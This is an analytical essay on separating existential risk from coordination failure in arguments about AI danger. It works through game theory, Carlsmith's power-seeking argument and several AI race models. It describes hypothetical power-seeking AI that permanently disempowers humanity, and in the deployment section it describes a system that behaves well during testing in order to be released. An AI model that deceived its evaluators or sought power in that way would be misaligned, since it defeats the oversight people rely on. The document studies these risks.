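# Telling existential risk apart from coordination failure in assessing AI threats

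## What existential risk and coordination failure each claim

People often combine existential risk and coordination failure when they argue about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A coordination failure is an outcome that several parties produce through separate choices, even though together they could have reached one they all preferred. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

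A typical argument is that companies and governments are racing to build powerful AI, that each cuts corners on safety for fear that the others will build it first, and that AI may therefore destroy humanity. This combines two claims, one about what AI could do to humanity and one about why developers take that risk. Either claim can be true when the other is false, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

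### How bad an existential catastrophe is

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect (scope) and how badly they affect each person (intensity). Scope can be personal, local or global. A harm is endurable if the victims can recover or cope, and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom uses the term "existential risk" only for harms that are both global and terminal, which would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

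Bostrom did not count a world war with conventional weapons, a major global recession or even a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade as existential risks, because humanity could eventually recover from each of them. He also excluded a small nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, though it could destroy the cities it hit. By the same standard, an AI system that crashed the world's banks would cause a disaster, but not an existential catastrophe unless the crash led to something humanity could never recover from.

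The philosopher Ord's short definition of an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes this definition along with his explanation that he does not mean to exclude other animals or the successors of our species. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists a world without humans, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and an inescapable dystopia. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential catastrophe* also says that our species could survive indefinitely and still fail to realize its potential. A regime that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow might therefore count.

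Philosophers still argue over the exact definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to judge a catastrophe by how things turn out or by the prospects beforehand, and whether what is lost is potential or expected value (the average value of possible futures, weighted by probability). These choices matter for borderline cases, such as an event that halves humanity's chances of a good future without ending them. They matter much less for telling existential risk apart from coordination failure, because neither Bostrom's definition nor Ord's mentions how many parties cause the disaster, or why.

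Calling something an existential risk is a weaker claim than it may sound, because Bostrom's account only requires that people cannot rule the outcome out, given what they know. He counts the first detonation of an atomic bomb as an existential risk because there was some concern at the time that the blast would ignite the atmosphere, although we now know this was physically impossible. Anyone who argues that AI poses an existential risk therefore still has to give some reason to think the probability is more than tiny.

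### Why the parties do not avoid a bad outcome

Game theory studies situations in which the result for each party depends on what the others choose. A game has players, a set of moves for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player by that player's own standards. Players need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that people who rationally pursue any goals, including generous ones, may all do worse than if they had not.

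Rasmusen (1998), in *Notes on the Prisoner's Dilemma*, works through the classic game with numbers. The police interrogate two prisoners, Row and Column, separately. If both deny the crime, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets eight. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Counting each year as minus one, and putting Row's payoff before Column's, the game looks like this:

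| | Column denies | Column confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Row denies | −1, −1 | −10, 0 |
| Row confesses | 0, −10 | −8, −8 |

If Column denies, Row gets one year for denying and none for confessing. If Column confesses, Row gets ten years for denying and eight for confessing. Row does better by confessing in both cases, so confessing is what game theorists call a dominant strategy, a move that is best whatever the other player does. Column faces the same possible sentences and also confesses, so each serves eight years when both could have served one by denying.

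Mutual confession is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A prisoner who switched to denying would serve ten years instead of eight. Mutual denial is not an equilibrium, because either prisoner could serve no time instead of one year by switching to confessing.

An AI race can have the same structure, with holding back in place of denying and racing in place of confessing. R is a player's payoff when both hold back, T when only that player races, S when only the rival races, and P when both race. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, which for the prisoners is 0 > −1 > −8 > −10. Racing is then dominant because T > R and P > S, but both players would have been better off holding back because R > P. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so we can identify the game without putting an exact figure on a catastrophe.

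The dilemma also does not depend on suspicion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that it should confess. Row would confess even if Column had sworn to deny and Row believed the promise. Talking helps the prisoners only if it leads to a change in the payoffs, such as an agreement with a penalty for breaking it.

### Where the prisoner's dilemma came from

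Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher introduced the game in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization where mathematicians worked on military strategy. They wanted to know whether people would settle on the Nash equilibrium when it paid them badly. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that two players played a hundred rounds in a row for pennies and could communicate only through their moves. Equilibrium play in every round would have earned one player nothing and the other 50 cents, while steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They made 40 cents and 65 cents.

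Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the view that people tend to choose equilibrium strategies. John Nash, who had worked out the equilibrium concept, objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one long game, in which each can punish the other for earlier betrayals. If such a game has no known last round, cooperating until the other player stops is itself an equilibrium. One pair of players is very little evidence, but Nash's objection is also relevant to AI, because developers and states choose repeatedly and a payoff table for a single round omits that.

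The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005) dates Tucker's handout, "A Two-Person Dilemma", to May 1950. Many accounts also credit Tucker with the name "prisoner's dilemma". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy used to do the same, but now reports that the name's earliest known use in print is in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa.

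### A narrow and a broad sense of coordination failure

Game theorists often reserve "coordination failure" for something narrower than the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the prosecutor gives a lone confessor two years instead of freedom and leaves the other sentences as they were. Row now does better by denying if Column denies (one year against two), but still does better by confessing if Column confesses (eight years against ten). The game is now a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, mutual denial and mutual confession, and both prisoners prefer mutual denial. If each confesses only because each expects the other to, they have failed to coordinate in the narrow sense. Roth uses the phrase in a similar way when he describes the economist Thomas Schelling's puzzles. In one, two people who could not communicate each wrote down a claim to part of $100, and they got their money only if the claims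 totaled no more than $100.

Below, "coordination failure" means, in the broad sense, any outcome of separate choices that every party ranks below another outcome they could have reached together. This covers both stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas. Neither player in a stag hunt wants to defect if the other cooperates, so they need assurance about each other, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma need different payoffs. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries to build AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. In this model, the race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a game with two equilibria, depending on how the gain from winning compares with the danger of rushing.

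Whether an outcome is a coordination failure also depends on who counts as a party. In an example from the economics website Econlib, Coca-Cola and Pepsi each earn 10 million dollars a month if both charge high prices. If only one cuts its price, it earns 12 million and its rival 7 million, and if both cut, each earns 9 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each firm earns more by cutting its price whatever the other does, but both earn less when both cut than when neither does. The price war is therefore a coordination failure between the two firms, but their customers get cheaper drinks and have no reason to want it fixed.

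An AI race may mainly hurt bystanders. Suppose two developers both prefer an open race to mutual restraint (a game called deadlock) while everyone else bears most of the danger. Then there is no coordination failure between the developers, however bad the race is for the world. *Game Theory*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, uses two kinds of problem to explain why AI races might continue even if all parties agree that the risk of catastrophe is high. The first is an equilibrium that is worse than it needs to be for every member of a group. The second is harm to outsiders, as when it is hard to make polluters pay for the damage they do to others. The two problems call for different responses. Racers in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome an enforceable deal, while racers in deadlock would have to be offered something in return for restraint, or forced into it.

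### The four combinations

Existential risk concerns how bad an outcome could be and how it would happen. Coordination failure concerns why the parties do not avoid an outcome that they all dislike. A threat can involve both, one or neither, because the size of a harm does not determine how separate choices combine.

| | Coordination failure | No coordination failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk** | Two developers skip safety tests to beat each other, though both would rather test, and one releases an AI system that nobody can stop. | A developer with no rivals gives an AI system the wrong goal, and nobody can stop it. |
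| **No existential risk** | Coca-Cola and Pepsi both cut their prices, and each earns less. | One company's chatbot gives customers wrong advice until the company repairs it. |

Bostrom gives examples for both sides of the top row. In one, people ask a superintelligence (an AI system far better than humans at almost every cognitive task) to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. Somebody made a mistake about its goals, and that mistake would be just as deadly if only one laboratory in the world were working on AI.

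His discussion of nanotechnology is different because it concerns separate choices as well as extinction. He cites an argument that tiny self-replicating machines would give rival states "dominant incentives" to build up their arsenals and to strike first, until a war destroys everyone. Dominant incentives give only two of the three inequalities that define a prisoner's dilemma, T > R and P > S. A coordination failure also requires that the rivals prefer mutual restraint to the build-up (R > P). That preference is easy to believe if the build-up ends in extinction, but it is a further premise and needs its own support.

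### Why a mistake matters

Suppose nobody knows how to give a superintelligence safe goals. A treaty between the United States and China could slow development and give researchers more time, but it would not make an unsafe design safe. The catastrophe would still happen if the two countries stopped racing and built that design together.

Suppose a reliable safety technique exists but delays its user by six months. A developer that expects to lose the race because of the delay has a reason to skip the technique. Further research helps only if it shortens the delay, whereas a rule that imposes the same delay on every rival removes that reason.

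Abraham and colleagues want their model to help policymakers distinguish risks that stem from the technology itself from risks that arise from incentives, but it only partly does this. In the model, both countries suffer catastrophic harm if either one accelerates, and neither does if both keep to a slower baseline. The model therefore assumes that all catastrophic danger comes from acceleration, and it cannot represent a design that would be equally deadly if one careful country built it slowly. It also uses a single number for the harm from uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and conflict between great powers. Humanity could recover from some of these events, so a high value for harm in the model does not necessarily mean an existential risk.

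### The procedure

Four steps, taken in this order, show where an argument about an AI threat belongs in the table:

1. Break the argument into premises. Write down each claim that the conclusion needs, and mark whether it concerns the harm and its mechanism or the choices of separate parties.
2. Test whether the danger would remain with a single developer. Remove every rival from the story and leave the technology as it is. If the danger remains, competition is not its only source.
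3. Write down the choices and identify the game. Name the players and their options, and rank the outcomes for each player, counting that player's share of any common catastrophe. Then compare the order of T, R, P and S with the prisoner's dilemma and with its relatives: the stag hunt, chicken, deadlock and harmony.
4. Check what the players believe and do. People act on the payoffs they perceive, so look for evidence of how large they think the risk is, and compare their conduct with what the game predicts.

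## Breaking an AI threat argument into its premises

The typical argument about an AI race starts with companies cutting corners and ends with the destruction of humanity, and it skips most of the steps between. A fuller version might be:

1. Companies will be able to build AI systems that could overpower humanity. (Technical)
2. Some of these systems will have goals that lead them to do so. (Technical)
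3. Safety tests would reveal those goals, but the tests take months. (Technical)
4. Each company will skip the tests, because it would otherwise lose to a rival. (Strategic)
5. Nobody will be able to stop such a system after its release. (Technical)
6. Permanent rule by such systems would be an existential catastrophe. (Evaluative)

Technical premises are about what AI systems would do, strategic premises are about what several parties would choose, and evaluative premises are about how bad the result would be. When it is hard to decide how to mark a premise, it helps to ask what evidence would settle it. Experiments on AI systems provide evidence about premise 2, while premise 4 needs evidence about what companies want and what they expect of each other. No experiment settles premise 6, because it depends on what we value about humanity's future. A premise that needs two sorts of evidence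 usually contains two claims, and it is better to split it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote out a more careful argument in this form for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith estimated how likely each premise was to come true by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones did. He did not sort the premises into kinds, but they can be marked like this:

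| Premise | Kind | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | Technical | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | Technical and strategic | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | Mostly technical | 40% | 20.8% |
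| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage. | Technical and strategic | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | Mostly technical | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | Evaluative | 95% | 5.1% |

The last product is Carlsmith's overall estimate of about 5%, made in April 2021. He called the numbers unstable, and found that low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so it does not show whether he had become more worried about the technology or about the people deploying it. Even certainty about premise 1 would raise the product only to about 8%, so he had probably changed his mind about at least one other premise.

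This form is useful because a critic can reject one premise and accept the others. Carlsmith's argument relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that power helps with so many different goals that capable planners would tend to seek it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defenses of this thesis do not establish a version strong enough for Carlsmith's argument. This is an objection to the technical premises, and it would be equally strong whether or not companies were racing.

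Other objections concern only how bad the outcome is. Someone could accept premises 1 to 5 and still expect a good future, for example because the AI systems would be conscious and happy. Carlsmith thinks this unlikely but treats it as a separate question. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also lists permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as two claims. Premises 4 and 5 also differ greatly in severity. The $1 trillion of damage in premise 4 is, by Carlsmith's figures, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so someone who accepts premise 4 and rejects premise 5 expects a terrible disaster from which humanity recovers.

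Splitting an argument into many premises may bias the overall estimate. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith may push estimates down by asking whether a catastrophe happens rather than whether humanity reaches a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith accepted that long chains of premises can mislead, but replied in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires.

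He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This shorter version is less useful for finding coordination failures because it hides most of the places where people make choices. It drops the premise about incentives and has no separate premise about what happens between deployment and humanity losing power.

### Incentives and deployment

Carlsmith defends premise 2 mainly on technical grounds, although it sounds like a claim about competition. His strongest reason is that planning and strategic awareness are useful for many of the tasks we want AI to do. He also uses "incentive" in a wide sense. If people will pay for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he would say there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would prefer fire-resistant ones.

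A company with no competitors could have all of these incentives. Premise 2 is strategic only in its claim that companies and governments also want such systems for business, politics and war, where a system's value depends partly on what opponents have. This claim alone does not establish a coordination failure, because everyone might prefer a world in which everyone builds such systems.

Premise 4 needs more of an explanation, because people do not normally use a technology just because it is hard to make safe. Carlsmith points out that if we could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people to stop flying, not to keep dying in crashes. He gives several reasons why someone might deploy a dangerous AI system anyway:

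- **Mistakes.** The developer may think the system is safe, perhaps because the system behaved well during testing in order to get released. No coordination failure is necessary for this.
- **Harm to others.** The developer may accept the risk because most of the cost would fall on other people, which need not involve a coordination failure between developers.
- **Competition.** The developer may cut back on safety to keep up with a rival, which could be a prisoner's dilemma.
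- **Numbers.** As more groups become able to build such systems, it becomes more likely that at least one of them is reckless. This is true even if none of them is racing.

He illustrates the temptation with an imaginary breed of chimpanzees that are much cleverer than humans and will work for food and entertainment. During a pandemic, people would want the chimpanzees to design a vaccine. Senate candidates would want their help to win, and those who refused it would lose to those who accepted. Someone with no rivals would still want the vaccine, but help with an election is only valuable if there is an opponent.

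Explaining his 65% for premise 4, Carlsmith says he is pessimistic about international coordination. He expects the less responsible actors to deploy risky systems first, and others to feel pressure to follow. But he does not think competition always has this effect. Drug companies also gain from being first, yet we do not see them race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces prevent it. The strategic part of premise 4 depends on whether AI developers would behave differently, which is an empirical question.

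### How much coordination would help

Suppose that an enforceable agreement between developers lowered the probability of premise 4 from 65% to 30%. The figure of 30% is invented, but it shows how the argument responds:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.024

Coordination cuts the risk by a little over half, from about 5.1% to about 2.4%. The rest remains because some developers would still deploy a dangerous system by mistake or outside the agreement. In practice, an agreement might lower the risk further by changing other premises. It could give researchers time to make safe systems easier to build (premise 3), or give governments time to respond to early failures (premise 5).

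The risk cannot be divided into one share from coordination failure and another from technology, because the catastrophe in this argument needs both a dangerous system and someone to deploy it. Suppose that, instead of the agreement, a better safety technique halved premise 3 from 40% to 20%. The total would fall to about 2.6%. The agreement alone removes 2.8 percentage points and the technique alone removes 2.6, which add up to more than the original 5.1 because the two remedies prevent some of the same disasters. With both in place, the total would be about 1.2%.

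### Accident, misuse and structure

Many writers sort whole threats into categories rather than marking premises. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe the usual division into accidents, in which an AI system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses AI unethically. They object that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They want analysts to look also at structure, meaning the environment and incentives that make people take risks.

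One of their examples is the railways of Europe before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped start the war and widen it. The trains worked properly and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect if it helped countries find each other's hidden nuclear missiles. A country that feared losing its missiles might strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve any AI.

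Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify a structural problem by asking whether the risk would have changed if one person had behaved differently. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and a terrorist with a change of heart might prevent a case of misuse, but in a structural problem the risk would stay about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

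This idea of structure is close to that of a strategic premise, but it is broader than coordination failure. It includes monopolies and the loss of privacy, which may benefit the companies responsible. Structural pressure can also take the form of a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. For example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and this put it at a disadvantage.

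The main difficulty with the three categories is that one event can belong to all of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

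*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by Jess Whittlestone, describes this as an accident with structural causes. A commenter replied that it was hardly an accident, since the engineers must have known the car would be less safe. The post's main author agreed that "accident" was only part of the description, and added that disasters often involve bad intentions, incompetence and bad incentives together. Another commenter suggested using lawyers' scale, which runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident. The same problem came up in the discussion of *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, where one participant placed negligence between accident and misuse.

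This objection is weaker against Zwetsloot and Dafoe than against people who sort each risk into just one of their categories, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as an additional perspective on all kinds of risk. *Clarifications* draws the same conclusion, and adds that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. The arithmetic above is another reason to agree.

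Marking each premise by type avoids the problem, because the premises can be of different kinds even if the event is hard to classify. In the Uber case, the claim that the brake would have worked is technical. The claim that engineers switched it off because of competitors and pressure inside the company is strategic, and the claim that one death is a tragedy but not an existential catastrophe is evaluative. To show a coordination failure as well, we would need evidence that Uber and its competitors would all have preferred stricter safety standards for everyone.

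### The AI race as an item in a list of risks

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) list four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. They define the race as competitive pressure that could make people deploy AI unsafely, "despite this being in no one's best interest", which is nearly a definition of coordination failure. They use "rogue AIs" for the problem of controlling systems more intelligent than we are, which covers the technical premises of an argument like Carlsmith's.

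Hendrycks and his colleagues call all four items causes and recognize that they interact. In one of their examples, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, and a malicious person gets hold of its leaked AI system. In another, a race leaves less time for safety research, and a company releases a system that nobody can control. The race makes both disasters more likely, but the harm comes from the malicious person in the first case and from the uncontrolled system in the second.

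Giving the race its own entry is reasonable for choosing policies, because regulation and international agreements can slow a race directly. But readers will make mistakes if they treat the four entries as separate outcomes. Someone who adds their estimated probability of a catastrophe from the race to that of one from rogue AIs will count the second example twice. They may also assume that ending the race would remove one danger and leave the other three unchanged, when it would reduce several and might eliminate none.

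*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) arranges the same material differently, by keeping the race to build AGI separate from most of its possible results. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is at least as capable as the most competent humans in every area of thought. It lists five catastrophic risks, including takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse by whoever controls AGI, and a war to stop a rival from getting it, and then argues that racing would increase such risks. The separation is incomplete because one of the five, a gradual loss of human control, already includes competition. The paper defines a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, so an argument about existential risk would still need a further evaluative premise.

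### Two common errors

A race to build AI is mainly evidence that people expect to gain from winning it, as when companies race to sell drugs and phones, so it is a mistake to treat the race as evidence that AI is lethal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it would allow a country to dominate the others, a country's security depends on who gets that control, and someone else is racing or soon will be. None of these implies that AI would escape human control, and the second assumes that the winner could control it. A race can make a dangerous technology more dangerous by leaving less time for testing, but the claim that the technology is dangerous needs separate evidence.

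The second error is to treat the fact that a technology could kill everyone as evidence of a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith mentions a virus designed to wipe out humanity, and notes that everyone involved in making it would have a strong incentive to keep it from getting out. If two laboratories both had the virus, neither would gain by releasing it first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about AGI. They present the race as a prisoner's dilemma to describe the view of people who favor racing, then reject that view, partly because they think the risks are too high for racing to be in anyone's interest. They may be wrong about how high the risks are or what the winner would gain. But anyone who argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma because AI is deadly still has to explain why a developer would do better by racing, even after counting its own share of the danger.

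## Testing whether the danger would remain with a single developer

One way to see how much of a danger comes from racing is to imagine a single developer with equally dangerous technology. That developer would have no rival to lose to, but it might still skip safety tests because they would delay its income by months and because other people would bear most of the harm if the system proved dangerous.

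Comparing the sole developer with a planner picks out this second motive. A planner, in economics, is an imaginary decision-maker who controls the technology and counts everyone's gains and losses. The full test asks how much risk of catastrophe each would take. The percentages here are invented:

| Who decides | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Several rivals, each serving its own interest | 10% |
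| A sole developer serving its own interest | 4% |
| A planner who counts everyone's losses | 1% |

Rivalry adds six percentage points, the difference between 10% and 4%. This is the rivalry gap. The three points between 4% and 1% are the outsider gap, which comes from harm that the developer does not bear. The last point is accepted risk, which even the planner takes because avoiding it would mean giving up benefits that the planner values more.

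An enforceable agreement between the rivals could close the rivalry gap but not the outsider gap, since the rivals would still ignore harm to everyone else. Legal liability might close the outsider gap by making developers pay for that harm. Neither remedy affects accepted risk, which falls only if the technology becomes safer or the planner becomes more cautious.

The rivalry gap is a coordination failure only if the rivals themselves would prefer the lower risk, which is not the case in deadlock.

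### A race in which all the danger comes from rivalry

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It works like this:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
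3. Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters. When μ is high, teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety is unlikely to change who wins.

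Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain equals the cost:

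*s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, the teams choose total safety. With five teams, μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, safety is 2/5 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity doubles safety to 4/5 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%.

A single team would win whatever it did, so lowering its safety could only hurt it. Both the team and a planner would therefore choose total safety. The rivalry gap accounts for the whole 60%, and the outsider gap and accepted risk are both zero.

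The race is also a coordination failure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the payoff is one fifth of the safety level. Each team can therefore expect 0.08 from the race, but could expect 0.20 if all teams took full precautions.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions that total safety is always possible and that the only drawback of safety is slower development. Like the model by Abraham and colleagues, this one cannot represent a design that would be deadly even without a race. It shows how rivalry could create a large risk, but it is not evidence that rivalry is the main source of danger from real AI systems.

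### The number of teams and what they know

Armstrong and his coauthors also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. For μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

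Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because teams can use it to judge when taking a risk would benefit them. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is. When teams know everyone's capability, each can see how close its nearest rival is.

Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team and enmity (*e*) is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.2. That would give the second team almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.3, because the second team would then have to drop all precautions just to catch up. The leader wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

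In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability than when they know their own or everyone's. But Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own if both enmity and μ are low. They also warned that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams may need to reach an agreement.

More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Splitting up a company might therefore reduce the risk, but only if the new teams did not know each other's capabilities.

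*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of developers, using a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A sole developer would not have this reason to take part, because there would be no catastrophe if it stayed out.

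Competition does not always make firms less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition can lead to too much or too little investment in safety research, depending on how its returns compare with those of other research. Many safety improvements also make a product better, and customers will pay for them. For everyday accidents, the rivalry gap could be negative, meaning that rivals would take less risk than a monopolist. The paper expresses more concern about catastrophic risks and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

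### Where a monopolist would stop

A sole developer takes no risk in Armstrong's model, but *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which it knowingly takes some. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits has some chance of occurring per unit of time, called the hazard. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

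A monopolist continues development until the annual hazard reaches the rate at which another year of progress would raise its profits. For example, it continues if that year would raise profits by 5% and the hazard is 4%.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that two rational firms that see each other's decisions immediately will push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, so rivalry cannot lower the risk in their model. The model assumes that a rival's technology never reduces a firm's percentage gain from further progress. The last firm still advancing therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

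There is also an upper bound on how far the firms will continue. A hypothetical firm that always believes its rival is about to stop would always overestimate how far ahead it could get, but even this firm would eventually find the hazard too high. When the technology reaches that point, either real firm can stop and be sure that the other will see it stop and do the same, so neither continues.

In one example, two firms sell the same product and better technology lowers their production costs. With a constant hazard of 0.5, a monopolist stops after 0.511 units of time and the rivals stop after at most 0.588. These times imply a 22.5% chance of disaster for the monopolist and at most 25.5% for the rivals. Rivalry therefore adds at most about three percentage points, so most of the danger would remain with a single developer.

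But the rivals would gain far more from an agreement than this small gap suggests. The example's "monopolist" is a firm whose competitor never gets started. It would finish with 44% more profit than it began with, partly by taking sales from that competitor. Two rivals that both stop at the upper bound finish with only 23% more, because each one's progress reduces the other's sales. That gain is too small to justify a 25.5% chance of losing everything, and the example's formulas imply that the two would have done best by agreeing to stop at the very start, which would have avoided the whole risk. It is therefore worth asking what the existing rivals would do if they decided jointly, as well as what one of them would do alone.

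These results also depend on the assumption that stopping is permanent and ends the danger. If firms can restart, the upper bound no longer applies. If existing systems stay dangerous, a firm compares how fast its profits are growing with how fast the hazard is rising, so a high but steady hazard gives it no reason to stop.

### Slow detection and distrust

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so," in *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The rest of the paper examines two possible reasons for that difficulty. Firms may be slow to learn that a rival has stopped, and they may doubt that a rival will ever stop.

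Suppose each firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first falls behind during the delay, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing. If the news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster eventually becomes certain, although both firms stop in other equilibria. If the news is faster, both firms stop in every equilibrium of the paper's main example, but each would prefer to stop second, so they may advance somewhat too far.

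In that example, if both firms kept racing, a disaster would happen after one unit of time on average. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay in news is longer than 15 units. At least with these numbers, slow news alone is therefore a fairly weak explanation for a fatal race, because both firms value a safe future much more than a temporary lead.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop, whatever happens. Stopping first is now a gamble on the rival's character as well as on how fast the news travels. There are three possibilities:

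- **Low trust.** Rational firms race forever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- **Medium trust.** Immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria.
- **High trust.** Immediate stopping is an equilibrium, and there is a limit on how likely two rational firms are to race forever. The limit falls as trust rises.

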